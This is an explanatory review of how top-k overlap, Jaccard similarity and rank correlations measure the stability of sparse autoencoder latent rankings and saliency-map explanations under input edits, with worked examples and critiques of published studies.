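# Top-k overlap and rank correlation as measures of how stable sparse autoencoder explanations are

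## What is being ranked when a sparse autoencoder explains an input?

Top-k overlap and rank correlation measure how closely two ranked lists agree. Top-k overlap is the fraction of the first k items that the lists share. Rank correlation compares the order of the items and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Researchers use both to test explanations of neural networks. They explain what a network does with an input, change the input slightly, explain it again and compare the two explanations. One kind of explanation uses a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that converts the internal state of a language model into a short list of "latents", each meant to stand for one concept. If swapping a word for its synonym changes that list a lot, a reader has reason to distrust the list. But researchers rank latents by two different quantities, and the same explanation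 can be stable under only one of them.

### From an activation vector to a list of latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and each token it computes a list of numbers, the activation vector, and later layers work from that vector. The single numbers are hard to interpret. One coordinate typically responds to several unrelated things, and the usual account is that the model represents many more concepts than the vector has coordinates, so concepts have to share. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activation vectors. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write the assumption as

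x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where x is the activation vector, b a constant, each d a direction that stands for a concept, and each f a non-negative amount of that concept. With more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so concepts interfere with one another a little.

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions and the amounts from data. It does so in three steps:

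p = E(x − b) + c

z = φ(p)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E and the offset c give each latent an encoder score, and p collects these scores. A selection rule φ sets most of them to zero, producing the code z, whose entries are the latents' activations. The decoder matrix D holds one direction per latent and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original vector x as x̂. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping z sparse. Karl Li (2026) reports in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that the public autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small research model, keep 16 of 32,768 latents at each token.

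The autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, so even a stable list of features omits some of what the model computes with. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that their autoencoders missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations.

### Which latents make the list

The selection rule matters for stability because it determines the active set, the latents left with a nonzero activation. Four rules are common. ReLU keeps every positive encoder score. JumpReLU keeps each score that exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. TopK keeps the largest scores, up to a fixed number called the active budget. BatchTopK pools the scores from a whole batch of inputs during training and keeps the largest, then switches to an estimated threshold when the autoencoder runs on a single input.

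If five latents have encoder scores of 3.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.6, ReLU keeps the first four. JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.0 keeps the first two, as does TopK with k = 2. If a change to the input then lowers the second score from 1.4 to 0.8 and leaves the others unchanged, the active set stays the same under ReLU and shrinks to the first latent under JumpReLU. TopK replaces the second latent with the third, even though the third latent's score has not changed.

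ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK let the number of active latents vary from input to input. TopK selects a fixed number, but a selected latent with a negative score is still set to zero, so the budget is only an upper limit on how many are active. In the example, this would happen to the fifth latent with a budget of five. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that as the budget grows, the lowest selected score is often negative. They count latents that drop out because others outrank them separately from those that drop out because their own scores fall below zero.

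A fixed budget also limits what a stable explanation can look like. Bolik and colleagues asked whether the latents for "shovel" stay active when the text mentions a yellow shovel, since the color doesn't change what the object is. Ideally, the old latents would remain and some new ones would join them. A TopK autoencoder that has already used its full budget cannot produce this result, because each new latent replaces an old one.

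### Ranking by activation and ranking by attribution

The simplest ranking sorts latents by their activations, the entries of z. It measures how strongly each latent responds to the input, without reference to any particular model output.

The alternative is to sort by attribution, an estimate of how much each latent contributes to an output that the researcher has chosen. Marks and colleagues use the example of a model that has processed "The teacher" and must continue with "is" or "are"; the output is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verbs. To find a latent's effect exactly, one would set its activation to zero, run the rest of the model again and see how far the output moves. Doing this for every latent takes a great many runs, so researchers approximate. The gradient of the output with respect to a latent is the rate at which the output changes as that latent's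 activation changes. If the rate stayed constant all the way down to zero, removing the latent would change the output by

attribution = activation × gradient

and one backward pass through the model supplies the gradients for all latents together. Marks and colleagues found the approximation accurate in most of the model but too low in the earliest layers. To correct for that they averaged the gradient over ten points along the way.

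Ranking latents by activation and ranking them by attribution can give opposite orders. A latent with activation 2.0 and gradient 0.5 has an attribution of 1.0, while one with activation 6.0 and gradient 0.05 has an attribution of 0.3.

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, measured how much rankings by activation and by attribution differ in practice. They gave Google's Gemma 2 9B short passages with questions about them, and ranked the latents of a layer-9 autoencoder both ways, averaging over the tokens of the prompt. About 103 latents were active per input, and each list held about half that number. Only 18.06% of the latents on the activation list were also on the attribution list. The attribution list also better identified the latents that the model relied on. On questions that the model had answered correctly, zeroing the ten most active latents reduced exact-match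 accuracy from 100% to 91.81%, while zeroing the ten with the highest attribution reduced it to 51.21%.

Attribution rankings also differ in how they treat negative attributions. Shu and colleagues keep only latents that push the output up, while Marks and colleagues select latents by the absolute size of their attribution. A latent that strongly suppresses the chosen output is therefore absent from the first ranking but near the top of the second, so two groups ranking by attribution could get different lists from the same model and sentence.

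An edit to the input can change the attribution ranking by changing activations or gradients. The earlier latent with activation 2.0 and gradient 0.5 has an attribution of 1.0. If an edit cuts its activation to 0.5 and leaves the gradient alone, its attribution drops to 0.25, below the other latent's 0.3. If the edit instead cuts the gradient to 0.1 and leaves the activation alone, the attribution drops to 0.2 and the order also flips, but a test that ranks by activation would show perfect stability because no activation has changed. The two changes can also cancel, since doubling the activation and halving the gradient leaves the attribution at 1.0.

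The selection rule also affects the ranking by attribution. If the rule sets a latent's activation to zero, its attribution is also zero, whatever its gradient, so the latent drops out of both rankings.

### Most stability tests rank by activation

Most published tests use activations, or only membership of the active set. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, compare the most active latents before and after an edit. Huang and colleagues track individual latents and estimate the probability that a latent active on a sentence stays active on a paraphrase. Bolik and colleagues compare whole active sets, as does *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which uses Jaccard overlap, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse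 Autoencoders* (2026) compares the active set of a clean prompt with that of an altered version. None of these comparisons can detect a change in the gradient.

Few tests rank by attribution, and none of those below is a clean measure of stability. The most direct is from Shu and colleagues, whose passages each carry several questions. For pairs of prompts that share a passage but differ in the question, the top lists by activation overlapped by 89.91%, and the top lists by attribution by only 50.46%. However, the questions have different answers. One asks what causes precipitation to fall (gravity), and another asks for a further form of precipitation (graupel). A ranking of what drives the output should change when the output changes, so the lower overlap does not establish that attribution is the less stable ranking. The experiment cannot separate how much of the gap comes from the new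 answer and how much from the new wording.

The same problem arises in Birardi and Paulo's (2025) *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, which uses a different method. They worked with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the computation of a model's layers and not just their contents, and selected latents by their influence on the answer. For each entity, such as a city whose state capital the model had to name, they wrote five prompts with different wording. They report mean Jaccard overlaps from 0.286 for questions about paintings to 0.465 for questions about US states, as evidence that latents persist across phrasings. However, these averages are over pairs of entities. The US set has 50 entities and 1,225 pairs, which is the number of ways to pick two entities out of 50. The overlaps therefore measure how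 much the explanations for two different answers have in common, and may well understate how stable the explanation of a single answer is.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) rewords the prompt while keeping the task fixed, but it ranks connections between a model's own components rather than latents. It ranks them by attribution, in models that grade text, and retraces them after a paraphrase of the instructions. For one model and task, the 200 strongest connections before and after had a Jaccard overlap of 74.9%. Random connections would give under 5%, and two halves of the same data gave 65–70%, so the paraphrase changed the ranking no more than a fresh sample of examples did. Renaming the labels of the prompt's fields lowered the overlap by another 10 to 25 percentage points. Attribution rankings can evidently stay stable under rewording, at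 least for units coarser than latents.

Other researchers treat the variation as noise to average away. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) phrases the same fact several ways, discards latents whose direction of change is inconsistent across the phrasings, and pools the attribution scores of the rest. This is a sensible way to get a more stable list, but it doesn't measure how unstable a list from one prompt would have been. The missing experiment is to reword the input without changing the answer, rank a sparse autoencoder's latents by attribution for each wording, and compare the rankings.

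### One model, two inputs, one number

All these tests keep the model and the autoencoder fixed. The researcher runs an input and a changed version of it, takes a list of latents from each, and reduces the two lists to one number. Because both lists come from the same autoencoder, latent 4,071 is the same latent in both, so it makes sense to count shared items.

Papers differ in which tokens they use to produce the list of features. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses the final token of the text. Li and colleagues also use the last position, but first append the words "The previous sentence is about" to draw out the meaning of the whole text. Bolik and colleagues pool the sets of active features over the tokens of one noun, and Shu and colleagues average over the entire prompt. A disturbance confined to one token has its full effect on a list taken from that token, but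 a smaller effect on an average over a hundred tokens.

The changes to the input differ in what they are meant to leave alone:

- **Random noise** has no aim. It suits images, where every pixel can shift a little. Text allows no such small steps, so the nearest thing is stray punctuation, one of the edits in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, which also adds irrelevant context and wraps the prompt in a different format.
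- **Synonym swaps** change one word and roughly keep the meaning. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 such variants of each input.
- **Paraphrases** reword the whole text, as in the tests by Huang and colleagues. A purer variant in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* prints the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and in Latin script, which alters the characters and none of the words.
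- **Adversarial edits** are the product of a search. Li and colleagues let an algorithm replace or append a single token, chosen to push the list as far as possible from the original or towards that of an unrelated text.

An adversarial score approximates the worst effect a one-token edit can have, while a synonym score averages over edits an ordinary writer might make. The same autoencoder could therefore have a low adversarial score and a high synonym score without contradiction.

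Top-k overlap can't meaningfully compare lists of latent numbers from different autoencoders, because the numbering is arbitrary. Latent 4,071 in one autoencoder has no counterpart at 4,071 in another, even if both were trained on the same model. *SALVE* (2025) reports results for ten autoencoders with the same architecture but different random starting points and data order. Each learned its own set of latents, although suppressing the main latent for a class had nearly the same effect in all ten.

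Latents must be matched across two autoencoders before their rankings can be compared. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) pairs latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and counts a latent as stable if its best match reaches 0.7. When the researchers randomly rotated one set of directions, no pair reached 0.7, so chance does not easily produce a match that good. A latent in a crowded region can still reach the threshold by pairing with a close neighbour of its true counterpart, so they also compared when the paired latents activate.

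## What did these scores show about saliency maps, and were they fair?

Researchers first used top-k overlap and rank correlation in this way on image classifiers. A saliency map explains a classifier's decision by giving each pixel an importance score, usually shown as a heat map over the image. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) asked whether a change too small for a viewer to notice could produce a very different map without changing the predicted label. They had practical reasons to ask, since a doctor who takes a biopsy where the map is brightest needs that spot to be in the same place on a near-identical scan.

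They used two measures to quantify "very different". Saliency methods rank all the pixels, so Spearman's rank correlation could compare the two rankings. They also used top-k overlap, because people mostly care about the most important pixels. They called both measures natural and gave little other justification.

### Random noise displaced most of the top pixels

The main experiment used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, that the classifier SqueezeNet had labelled correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues computed the maps in three ways:

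- **Simple gradients** score a pixel by how fast the class score changes as that pixel changes.
- **Integrated gradients** average this rate over a series of images between a reference image and the real one, then multiply by the difference between the two.
- **DeepLIFT** passes importance backwards through the network, measured against a reference image.

They set k to 1,000, about 2% of the pixels. No pixel's value could change by more than a fixed amount, at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. As a control, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel's value by that amount. Their attacks took 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the map most. One attack lowered the importance of the original top pixels, one moved the map's centre of mass, and one increased the importance of a region the attacker chose.

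Even the control, random noise of size 8, left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place on average for all three methods. The attacks lowered both scores much further without changing any label or the classifier's confidence much. Integrated gradients was the most stable method. In one example, a targeted attack moved the map for a trailer truck to a cloud above the truck.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested influence functions, which explain a prediction by ranking the training images that affected it most. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pictures to tell roses from sunflowers, then altered each of 200 test images to push its three most influential training images down the ranking. At size 8, only 2 of the top 5 training images stayed in the top 5 on average, and the rankings before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Here random noise changed the rankings much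 less than the attack did, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 even at size 10.

### The Hessian argument

Why would such a small change move the map? Call the class score S(x), where x is the image. The simple-gradient map is the gradient of S, and a small change δ to the image alters it by approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. It records how the gradient at one pixel changes when another pixel changes. In a linear model H is zero and the map is the same for every image. The simplest model with a map that can change is a single weighted sum w·x passed through a curved function g. Its gradient is w × g′(w·x), so each pixel's gradient changes by the relative amount

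(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With the length of w held fixed, that sum can grow with the square root of the number of pixels, so changes to many pixels, each too small to see, can add up to a large change in w·δ. The CIFAR-10 results fit this, since those images are much smaller and their maps were more robust.

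This one-unit model multiplies every pixel's gradient by the same factor, so the order of the pixels doesn't change and both scores stay at 1. Changing the order takes several units with different weights, some of which gain influence while others lose it. Ghorbani and colleagues describe realistic networks as made of roughly linear pieces, so an image near a boundary can cross into a piece whose gradient points in another direction. The one-unit model also fits random noise poorly, because random signs mostly cancel and w·δ no longer grows with the number of pixels. The argument therefore explains the attacks better than it explains the loss of 70% of the top pixels to noise.

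Later evidence supports the link to curvature. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) argues that training with a large learning rate gives a network less curvature with respect to its inputs, and therefore steadier gradient maps. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the paper's measure of how far an attacker can turn the map fell from 0.61 to 0.10, on a scale that runs to about 2, while accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. The benefit often did not extend to maps built from attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of a transformer's input draws on the others. Curvature does not govern those maps in the same way.

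A low score does not necessarily mean that a saliency map is wrong. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, so if the sensitivity really is different at the neighbouring input, both maps are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise attribute the difference to the fragility of the network, not to a fault in the saliency method. The same reasoning applies to latents ranked by attribution, because attribution contains a gradient. It gives no reason to expect fragility when latents are ranked by activation.

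### A shift of one pixel counts as a loss

Ghorbani and colleagues had evidence that their two scores did not fully capture visible change in the maps. The attacks on the top pixels and on the centre of mass did about equally well on both scores, but the centre-of-mass attack changed the maps more visibly. In an appendix, they measured how far the map's centre of mass had moved and found that this tracked visible change better than either overlap or rank correlation. They also noted that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, only local pockets, which seems at odds with the figure of under 30%.

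Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that top-k overlap penalizes shifts too small to matter to a viewer. If a map marks a vertical line one pixel wide, and a change to the image moves the marked line one pixel to the right, a viewer sees the same explanation but the top-k overlap is zero. Random noise causes many such small shifts, so it can look like a strong attack.

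Their remedy is to accept near misses. Let A be the set of top-k pixels before the change and B the set after it. Widen A to N(A), which adds every pixel within w rows and w columns of a pixel in A. The tolerant overlap is then

|N(A) ∩ B| / k

or, widening the other set, |A ∩ N(B)| / k. With w = 0 both are the plain overlap. With w = 1 each pixel brings along the 3 × 3 square around it, and the shifted line scores 1. For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues average the map over the same squares before ranking.

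Plain and tolerant overlap can differ greatly. When the original study's top-k attack was applied to integrated-gradient maps on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing), plain overlap was near 40%, while tolerant overlap with 3 × 3 squares was above 90%. In a test of random noise on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, allowing 7 × 7 squares raised overlap from 38% to 79% for simple gradients and from 26% to 71% for integrated gradients.

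In their own results, noise looks like a strong attack on Fashion MNIST but less so on two other datasets. Under plain overlap, noise left 54% of the top pixels in the top k on Fashion MNIST, not far above what the attack left. It left 82% on both flower photographs and traffic signs.

### How much of the criticism holds

A more tolerant score is higher for unrelated maps too. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and k was 100, so two random sets of top pixels would share about 13% of their pixels. The 3 × 3 squares around 100 random pixels cover roughly 70% of the image, so the tolerant overlap would be about 70% by chance. A plain score of 40% is therefore about a third of the way from chance to a perfect match, and a tolerant score of 90% is about two thirds of the way. The tolerance does make the maps look more alike, but by less than the rise from 40% to 90% suggests.

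Wider squares make this worse. For the flower photographs, at 128 × 128 pixels with k = 1,000, the 7 × 7 squares around randomly scattered pixels would cover about 95% of the image. On ImageNet they would cover about 60%. These figures are rough because the top pixels in real maps cluster, which makes their squares overlap. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, had a tolerant overlap of only 25% on ImageNet, far below what scattered pixels would get. Kamath and colleagues also propose spreading out the top pixels by excluding those near a pixel already chosen. This raised that method's score to 75%, but it also raises the score that chance alone could reach, because 1,000 squares of 49 pixels would cover 95% of an ImageNet picture if none overlapped.

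In one of their MNIST examples, the tolerant score failed to reflect a visible difference between two maps. They compared the effect of noise drawn separately for each image with that of a single noise pattern applied to every image. The single pattern changed the map more visibly, and its plain overlap was lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.68 for separate noise. Its tolerant overlap was slightly higher, at 1.00 compared with 0.99.

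Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people, and report that 70% of responses agreed with the tolerant score and 30% with plain overlap. I would not put much weight on the 70%, because the way they sorted the answers favours their score. They counted a response for plain overlap only if the person preferred the original map to the altered one. They counted it for the tolerant score if the person found the maps the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the altered map. Someone who saw a difference and picked a favourite at random would count for the tolerant score half the time.

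I think the random-noise result no longer counts as evidence that explanations change in ways that matter to a viewer, because both groups observed that noise mostly shuffles pixels locally. The attacks are stronger evidence. On the flower photographs, both plain and tolerant overlap stayed below about 0.4 after the top-k attack, and a map that moves from a truck to a cloud has moved much further than a 3 × 3 square can allow for. The high tolerant scores elsewhere also come from attacks aimed at plain overlap. When Kamath and colleagues aimed the attack at the tolerant score instead, the attack became weaker, which they take to mean that strong attacks on that score need new ideas. Nobody has yet established how low an attacker could push the tolerant score.

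The influence-function result also stands, because training images are not arranged in a grid as pixels are, so a near miss is undefined. The same is true of latents, whose numbering is arbitrary. A tolerant score for them would need another definition of nearness.

### From pixels to words

For text, researchers had to change the edits, and also k, because a sentence has perhaps twenty words, too few for a top 1,000. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) swapped words for near-synonyms and compared the top 50% of words. They kept Spearman's correlation but replaced negative values with zero, because they considered a negative correlation meaningless when measuring only how much rankings differ.

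Both choices raise the score for unrelated rankings. Two random selections of half the words in a sentence share 50% of their words on average. Clipping negative correlations to zero stops them from cancelling the positive ones, so the average correlation for unrelated rankings of ten words is about 0.13 instead of zero.

That matters for reading their results. On movie-review sentences, with integrated gradients and the language model DistilBERT, the overlap fell to 0.60 once the search had changed 40–50% of the words. Choosing among the candidate swaps at random gave 0.62. Both are close to the 0.50 expected by chance, and the search hardly beat random choice. Rank correlation separated them better, at 0.31 against 0.47. With under 10% of the words changed it was 0.65 against 0.80. (For LIME, the other explanation method they tested, the paper prints identical numbers for overlap and correlation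 on these sentences, evidently by mistake.)

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, measured overlap in the top 10%, 30% and 50% of words, because their texts ranged from short news items to articles of over 900 words. They also reported Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, and included a random attack for comparison. They justified these scores as matching human judgement, citing Ghorbani and colleagues among others. That is a generous reading, because Ghorbani and colleagues found that a different measure was closer to what people see.

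In their lead example, a news item about Romania offering the United States a military base, the attack replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton" and "location" with "places". The correlation between the word scores before and after the edit fell to −0.07, while the classifier's label stayed the same. But the edited text names a different politician, so some change in the explanation is reasonable. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) addresses this kind of problem with a robustness measure that accounts for both the change in the explanation and how noticeable the edit is.

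Synonyms cause the same problem in text that one-pixel shifts cause in images. If an edit replaces "vomit" with "puked" and "puked" takes its place in the explanation, a comparison of word lists counts one word as lost and another as gained. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, measured how much this matters for LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the similarity of two explanations below a threshold. On descriptions of medical symptoms, with the threshold at 50%, 98% of attacks succeeded under Jaccard overlap, but 8% did when synonyms counted as partial matches. Studies that compare word positions, as Sinha and colleagues do, avoid this problem because the new word keeps the old one's position.

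The choice of score affected the results as much as the synonyms did. One pair of explanations, from a sentence about heartburn, scored from 0.10 to 0.90 depending on the measure. Burger and colleagues favour rank-biased overlap, which compares two ranked lists at every depth and gives more weight to the top ranks. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) had already chosen it for text, after a simulation in which other measures gave zero similarity for more than half of 50,000 shuffled lists.

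Their conclusion that Kendall's tau is far too sensitive, however, is based on a nonstandard formula, which counts the positions at which two lists hold different words. If the last of 20 words moves to the front, every position differs and the similarity is zero. Standard Kendall's tau counts pairs of words in reversed order and would be 0.8. Their "Spearman" is also not the usual correlation but the footrule, a sum of rank differences. Neither result is much evidence about the coefficients that sparse autoencoder studies would use.

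### Current views on relying on the scores

Recent work mostly keeps the scores but limits what people should conclude from them. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Spearman's and Kendall's correlations for tabular data but a structural similarity measure for images, because pixels have a spatial layout. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) work out how far down a ranking the order stays reliable when the explanation method has a random component.

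That kind of randomness can be considerable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reruns SHAP, a method that estimates each feature's contribution by sampling, on the same input and model. On one credit dataset, almost no comparisons counted as unstable when measured by the distance between score vectors, but 10–65% did when measured by the overlap of the top three features. Swaps between features with close scores explain only part of this difference, because in one setup the top feature lost first place in 20–30% of runs.

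*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which evaluates methods that explain why a model is uncertain, is more favourable to rank correlation. It finds that a repeatability score based on Spearman's correlation orders the methods consistently across samples. A score can be good for comparing two methods even if its absolute value is hard to interpret.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) return to the question of whether a low stability score reflects a fragile saliency method or a fragile network. They trained a good and a poor network on the same data and ranked saliency methods by an existing stability measure, a distance between maps. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients came last for the good network and fourth for the poor one. They propose comparing maps only between inputs that the network treats as similar, and under their measure the order of the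 methods was the same for both networks. Their definition of "similar" is loose, because it lets the predicted class's score differ by up to 5, which on its own can change the odds of that class about 150-fold. Restricting the comparison to similar inputs still seems right to me. They also found that SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, was the second most stable method but the worst at identifying the pixels the network relied on.

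Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that a single robustness measure, or several correlated ones, can mislead. Their clearest example is a ResNet-50 whose activation functions they replaced with smoother ones after training. An attacker could no longer change its saliency maps at all, but its accuracy had fallen to 10%, the level of random guessing.

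## How is each score computed, and what does it see?

Eight latents are enough to show how the scores differ. Suppose that they have these encoder scores before and after an edit to the input:

| Latent | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 9.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score after | 8.8 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.05 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
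| Rank before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank after | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

No encoder score changes by more than 0.2, but D, E and F start so close together that D falls from fourth place to sixth. If the autoencoder uses TopK to keep only the four highest scores, E replaces D in the active set.

### Top-k overlap and Jaccard similarity

Let T be the set of the k highest-scoring latents before the edit and T′ the same set after it. Then

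top-k overlap = |T ∩ T′| / k

where the bars stand for the number of latents in a set and ∩ for the latents in both. The top three are A, B and C both times, so the overlap at k = 3 is 1.0. At k = 4 it is 0.75, because E has replaced D. At k = 5 it is 0.8, because F has replaced D, and at k = 6 it is back to 1.0.

Jaccard similarity divides by the number of latents in either set instead of by k:

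Jaccard = |T ∩ T′| / |T ∪ T′|

At k = 4 the two lists share three latents and contain five between them, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.6. For lists of equal length, an overlap of o corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of o / (2 − o), which is lower than o except at 0 and 1. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) points out that a Jaccard similarity of 0.50 means that a third of the list is new. That is the same amount of change as an overlap of 0.67 in another paper. The conversion is exact for one pair of lists but only approximate for averages over many pairs.

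Neither score depends on the order within the lists. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* gives the example of a three-item list and its reverse, which have a Jaccard similarity of 1. The size of the activations doesn't affect either score, so losing D, the weakest of the top four, lowers each score exactly as much as losing A.

Top-k overlap needs two lists of the same length. Active sets under ReLU and JumpReLU vary in size, so researchers have to choose what to divide by. If an edit keeps all four active latents and adds four new ones, the Jaccard similarity between the active sets before and after the edit is 4/8 = 0.5. The lost-latent rate of Bolik and colleagues, the share of originally active latents that are no longer active, is 0. This one-sided rate suits their yellow shovel test better, because Jaccard similarity would count any new latents for "yellow" as instability.

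*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* reports one-sided rates in both directions alongside Jaccard similarity. When the edit replaced a noncritical word with another of the same type, such as one name with another, 13.3% of the original latents dropped out, and 13.3% of the latents active afterwards were new. The Jaccard similarity was 0.776, and reading it as the share of latents that survived would overstate the change.

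Huang and colleagues also use a one-sided measure, but theirs follows one latent across many texts, whereas a lost-latent rate covers all the latents active on one text. A rarely active latent has little effect on the average lost-latent rate, even if it disappears from nearly every paraphrase, but the per-latent measure shows this failure clearly.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho compares the two rankings latent by latent. If d is the difference between a latent's two ranks and n is the number of latents, then

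ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

D moved two places, and E and F moved one place each, so Σd² is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/504 = 0.93. When there are no ties, this formula gives the same result as Pearson's correlation between the two sets of ranks, which measures how closely they follow a straight line.

Kendall's tau compares latents two at a time. A pair is concordant if the same latent ranks higher on both inputs, and discordant if the order reverses:

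τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Eight latents form 28 pairs. The edit reverses only D–E and D–F, so τ is (26 − 2)/28 = 0.86. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes tau in the same way, as an average of +1s and −1s over pairs, after naming the tie-corrected version, which has the same value when there are no ties. (The items it ranks are whole autoencoders, ordered by how interpretable they are and by how well they steer a model.)

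Both coefficients need a rank for every latent, so the example uses encoder scores from before TopK. TopK sets four of the eight activations to zero, which leaves those four latents tied.

Rho (ρ) is computed from the squared distance each latent moves, and tau (τ) from the number of reversed pairs, so which of two edits looks more damaging can depend on the measure. If A falls from first to fourth place and B, C and D each move up one, ρ is 0.86 and τ is 0.79. If instead A swaps with B, C with D, E with F and G with H, ρ is higher, at 0.90, but τ is lower, at 0.71.

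Neither coefficient depends on the size of the encoder scores or on where in the ranking a swap happens. The scores of A and B differ by 3.0 and those of G and H by 0.3, but swapping either pair alone gives ρ = 0.98 and τ = 0.93. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* raises this objection in support of rank-biased overlap, which gives the top ranks more weight.

The objection is far more serious for a full-sized autoencoder. In one with 32,768 latents and an active budget of 16, like the public ones for Pythia-70M, swapping the top 16 latents with the next 16 and moving nothing else replaces the entire active set. Rho over all the encoder scores still rounds to 1.00000000, because more than 32,000 latents keep their ranks.

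### Six scores from interviews with data scientists

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what counts as a disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction. Of these, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 different signs (a feature that speaks for the prediction in one explanation and against it in the other) and 18 a different order among the top features. Another common answer, from 16 of them, was a reversal between particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. The study turned these answers into six scores:

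- Feature agreement is top-k overlap under another name.
- Rank agreement counts a feature only if it is in both top-k lists and at the same position in both.
- Sign agreement counts a feature only if it is in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's rho over a set of features that the user selects.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in such a set that have the same order in both explanations.

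The first four divide by k. Rank agreement is the strictest score that makes sense for activations, and in the example it moves against top-k overlap:

| k | Top-k overlap | Jaccard similarity | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The overlap recovers from k = 4 to k = 6 because D, E and F end up in both lists. Rank agreement keeps falling because none of the three is in its old position. Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and also found that rank agreement fell as k grew.

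Rank agreement can be zero even when two lists share all but one latent, in the same order. This happens when a new latent enters at the top and pushes every other latent down a place. On news texts with k = 11, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, while feature agreement reached 0.61 for one pair of gradient methods. Low rank agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that the lists have different members.

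When there are no ties, pairwise rank agreement equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau, so the two measures carry the same information. In the example, pairwise rank agreement is 26/28 = 0.93. A value of 0.5 corresponds to a tau of zero, though it may look like moderate agreement.

The last two scores can depend strongly on which features the user chooses. Rho is 0.93 over all eight latents but −0.5 over D, E and F alone. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, use the same six scores but compute these two over all features, so their values are not directly comparable with those for a hand-picked set.

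Signs matter only for attributions, because activations are never negative and so their sign agreement is the same as their top-k overlap. Suppose the eight numbers are attributions and the edit turns C's 4.0 into −3.9. Krishna and colleagues rank by absolute size, so the overlap at k = 3 stays at 1.0 and sign agreement drops to 0.67. Shu and colleagues keep only latents that push the output up, so under their rule C would leave the list and the overlap itself would be 0.67.

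Rank correlations also depend on whether features are ranked by signed or absolute value. Schwarzschild and colleagues rank them by absolute value before computing rho. If an edit reversed the sign of every attribution, their rho would be 1, while a rho on the signed values would be −1. A study of attribution rankings has to state which it uses.

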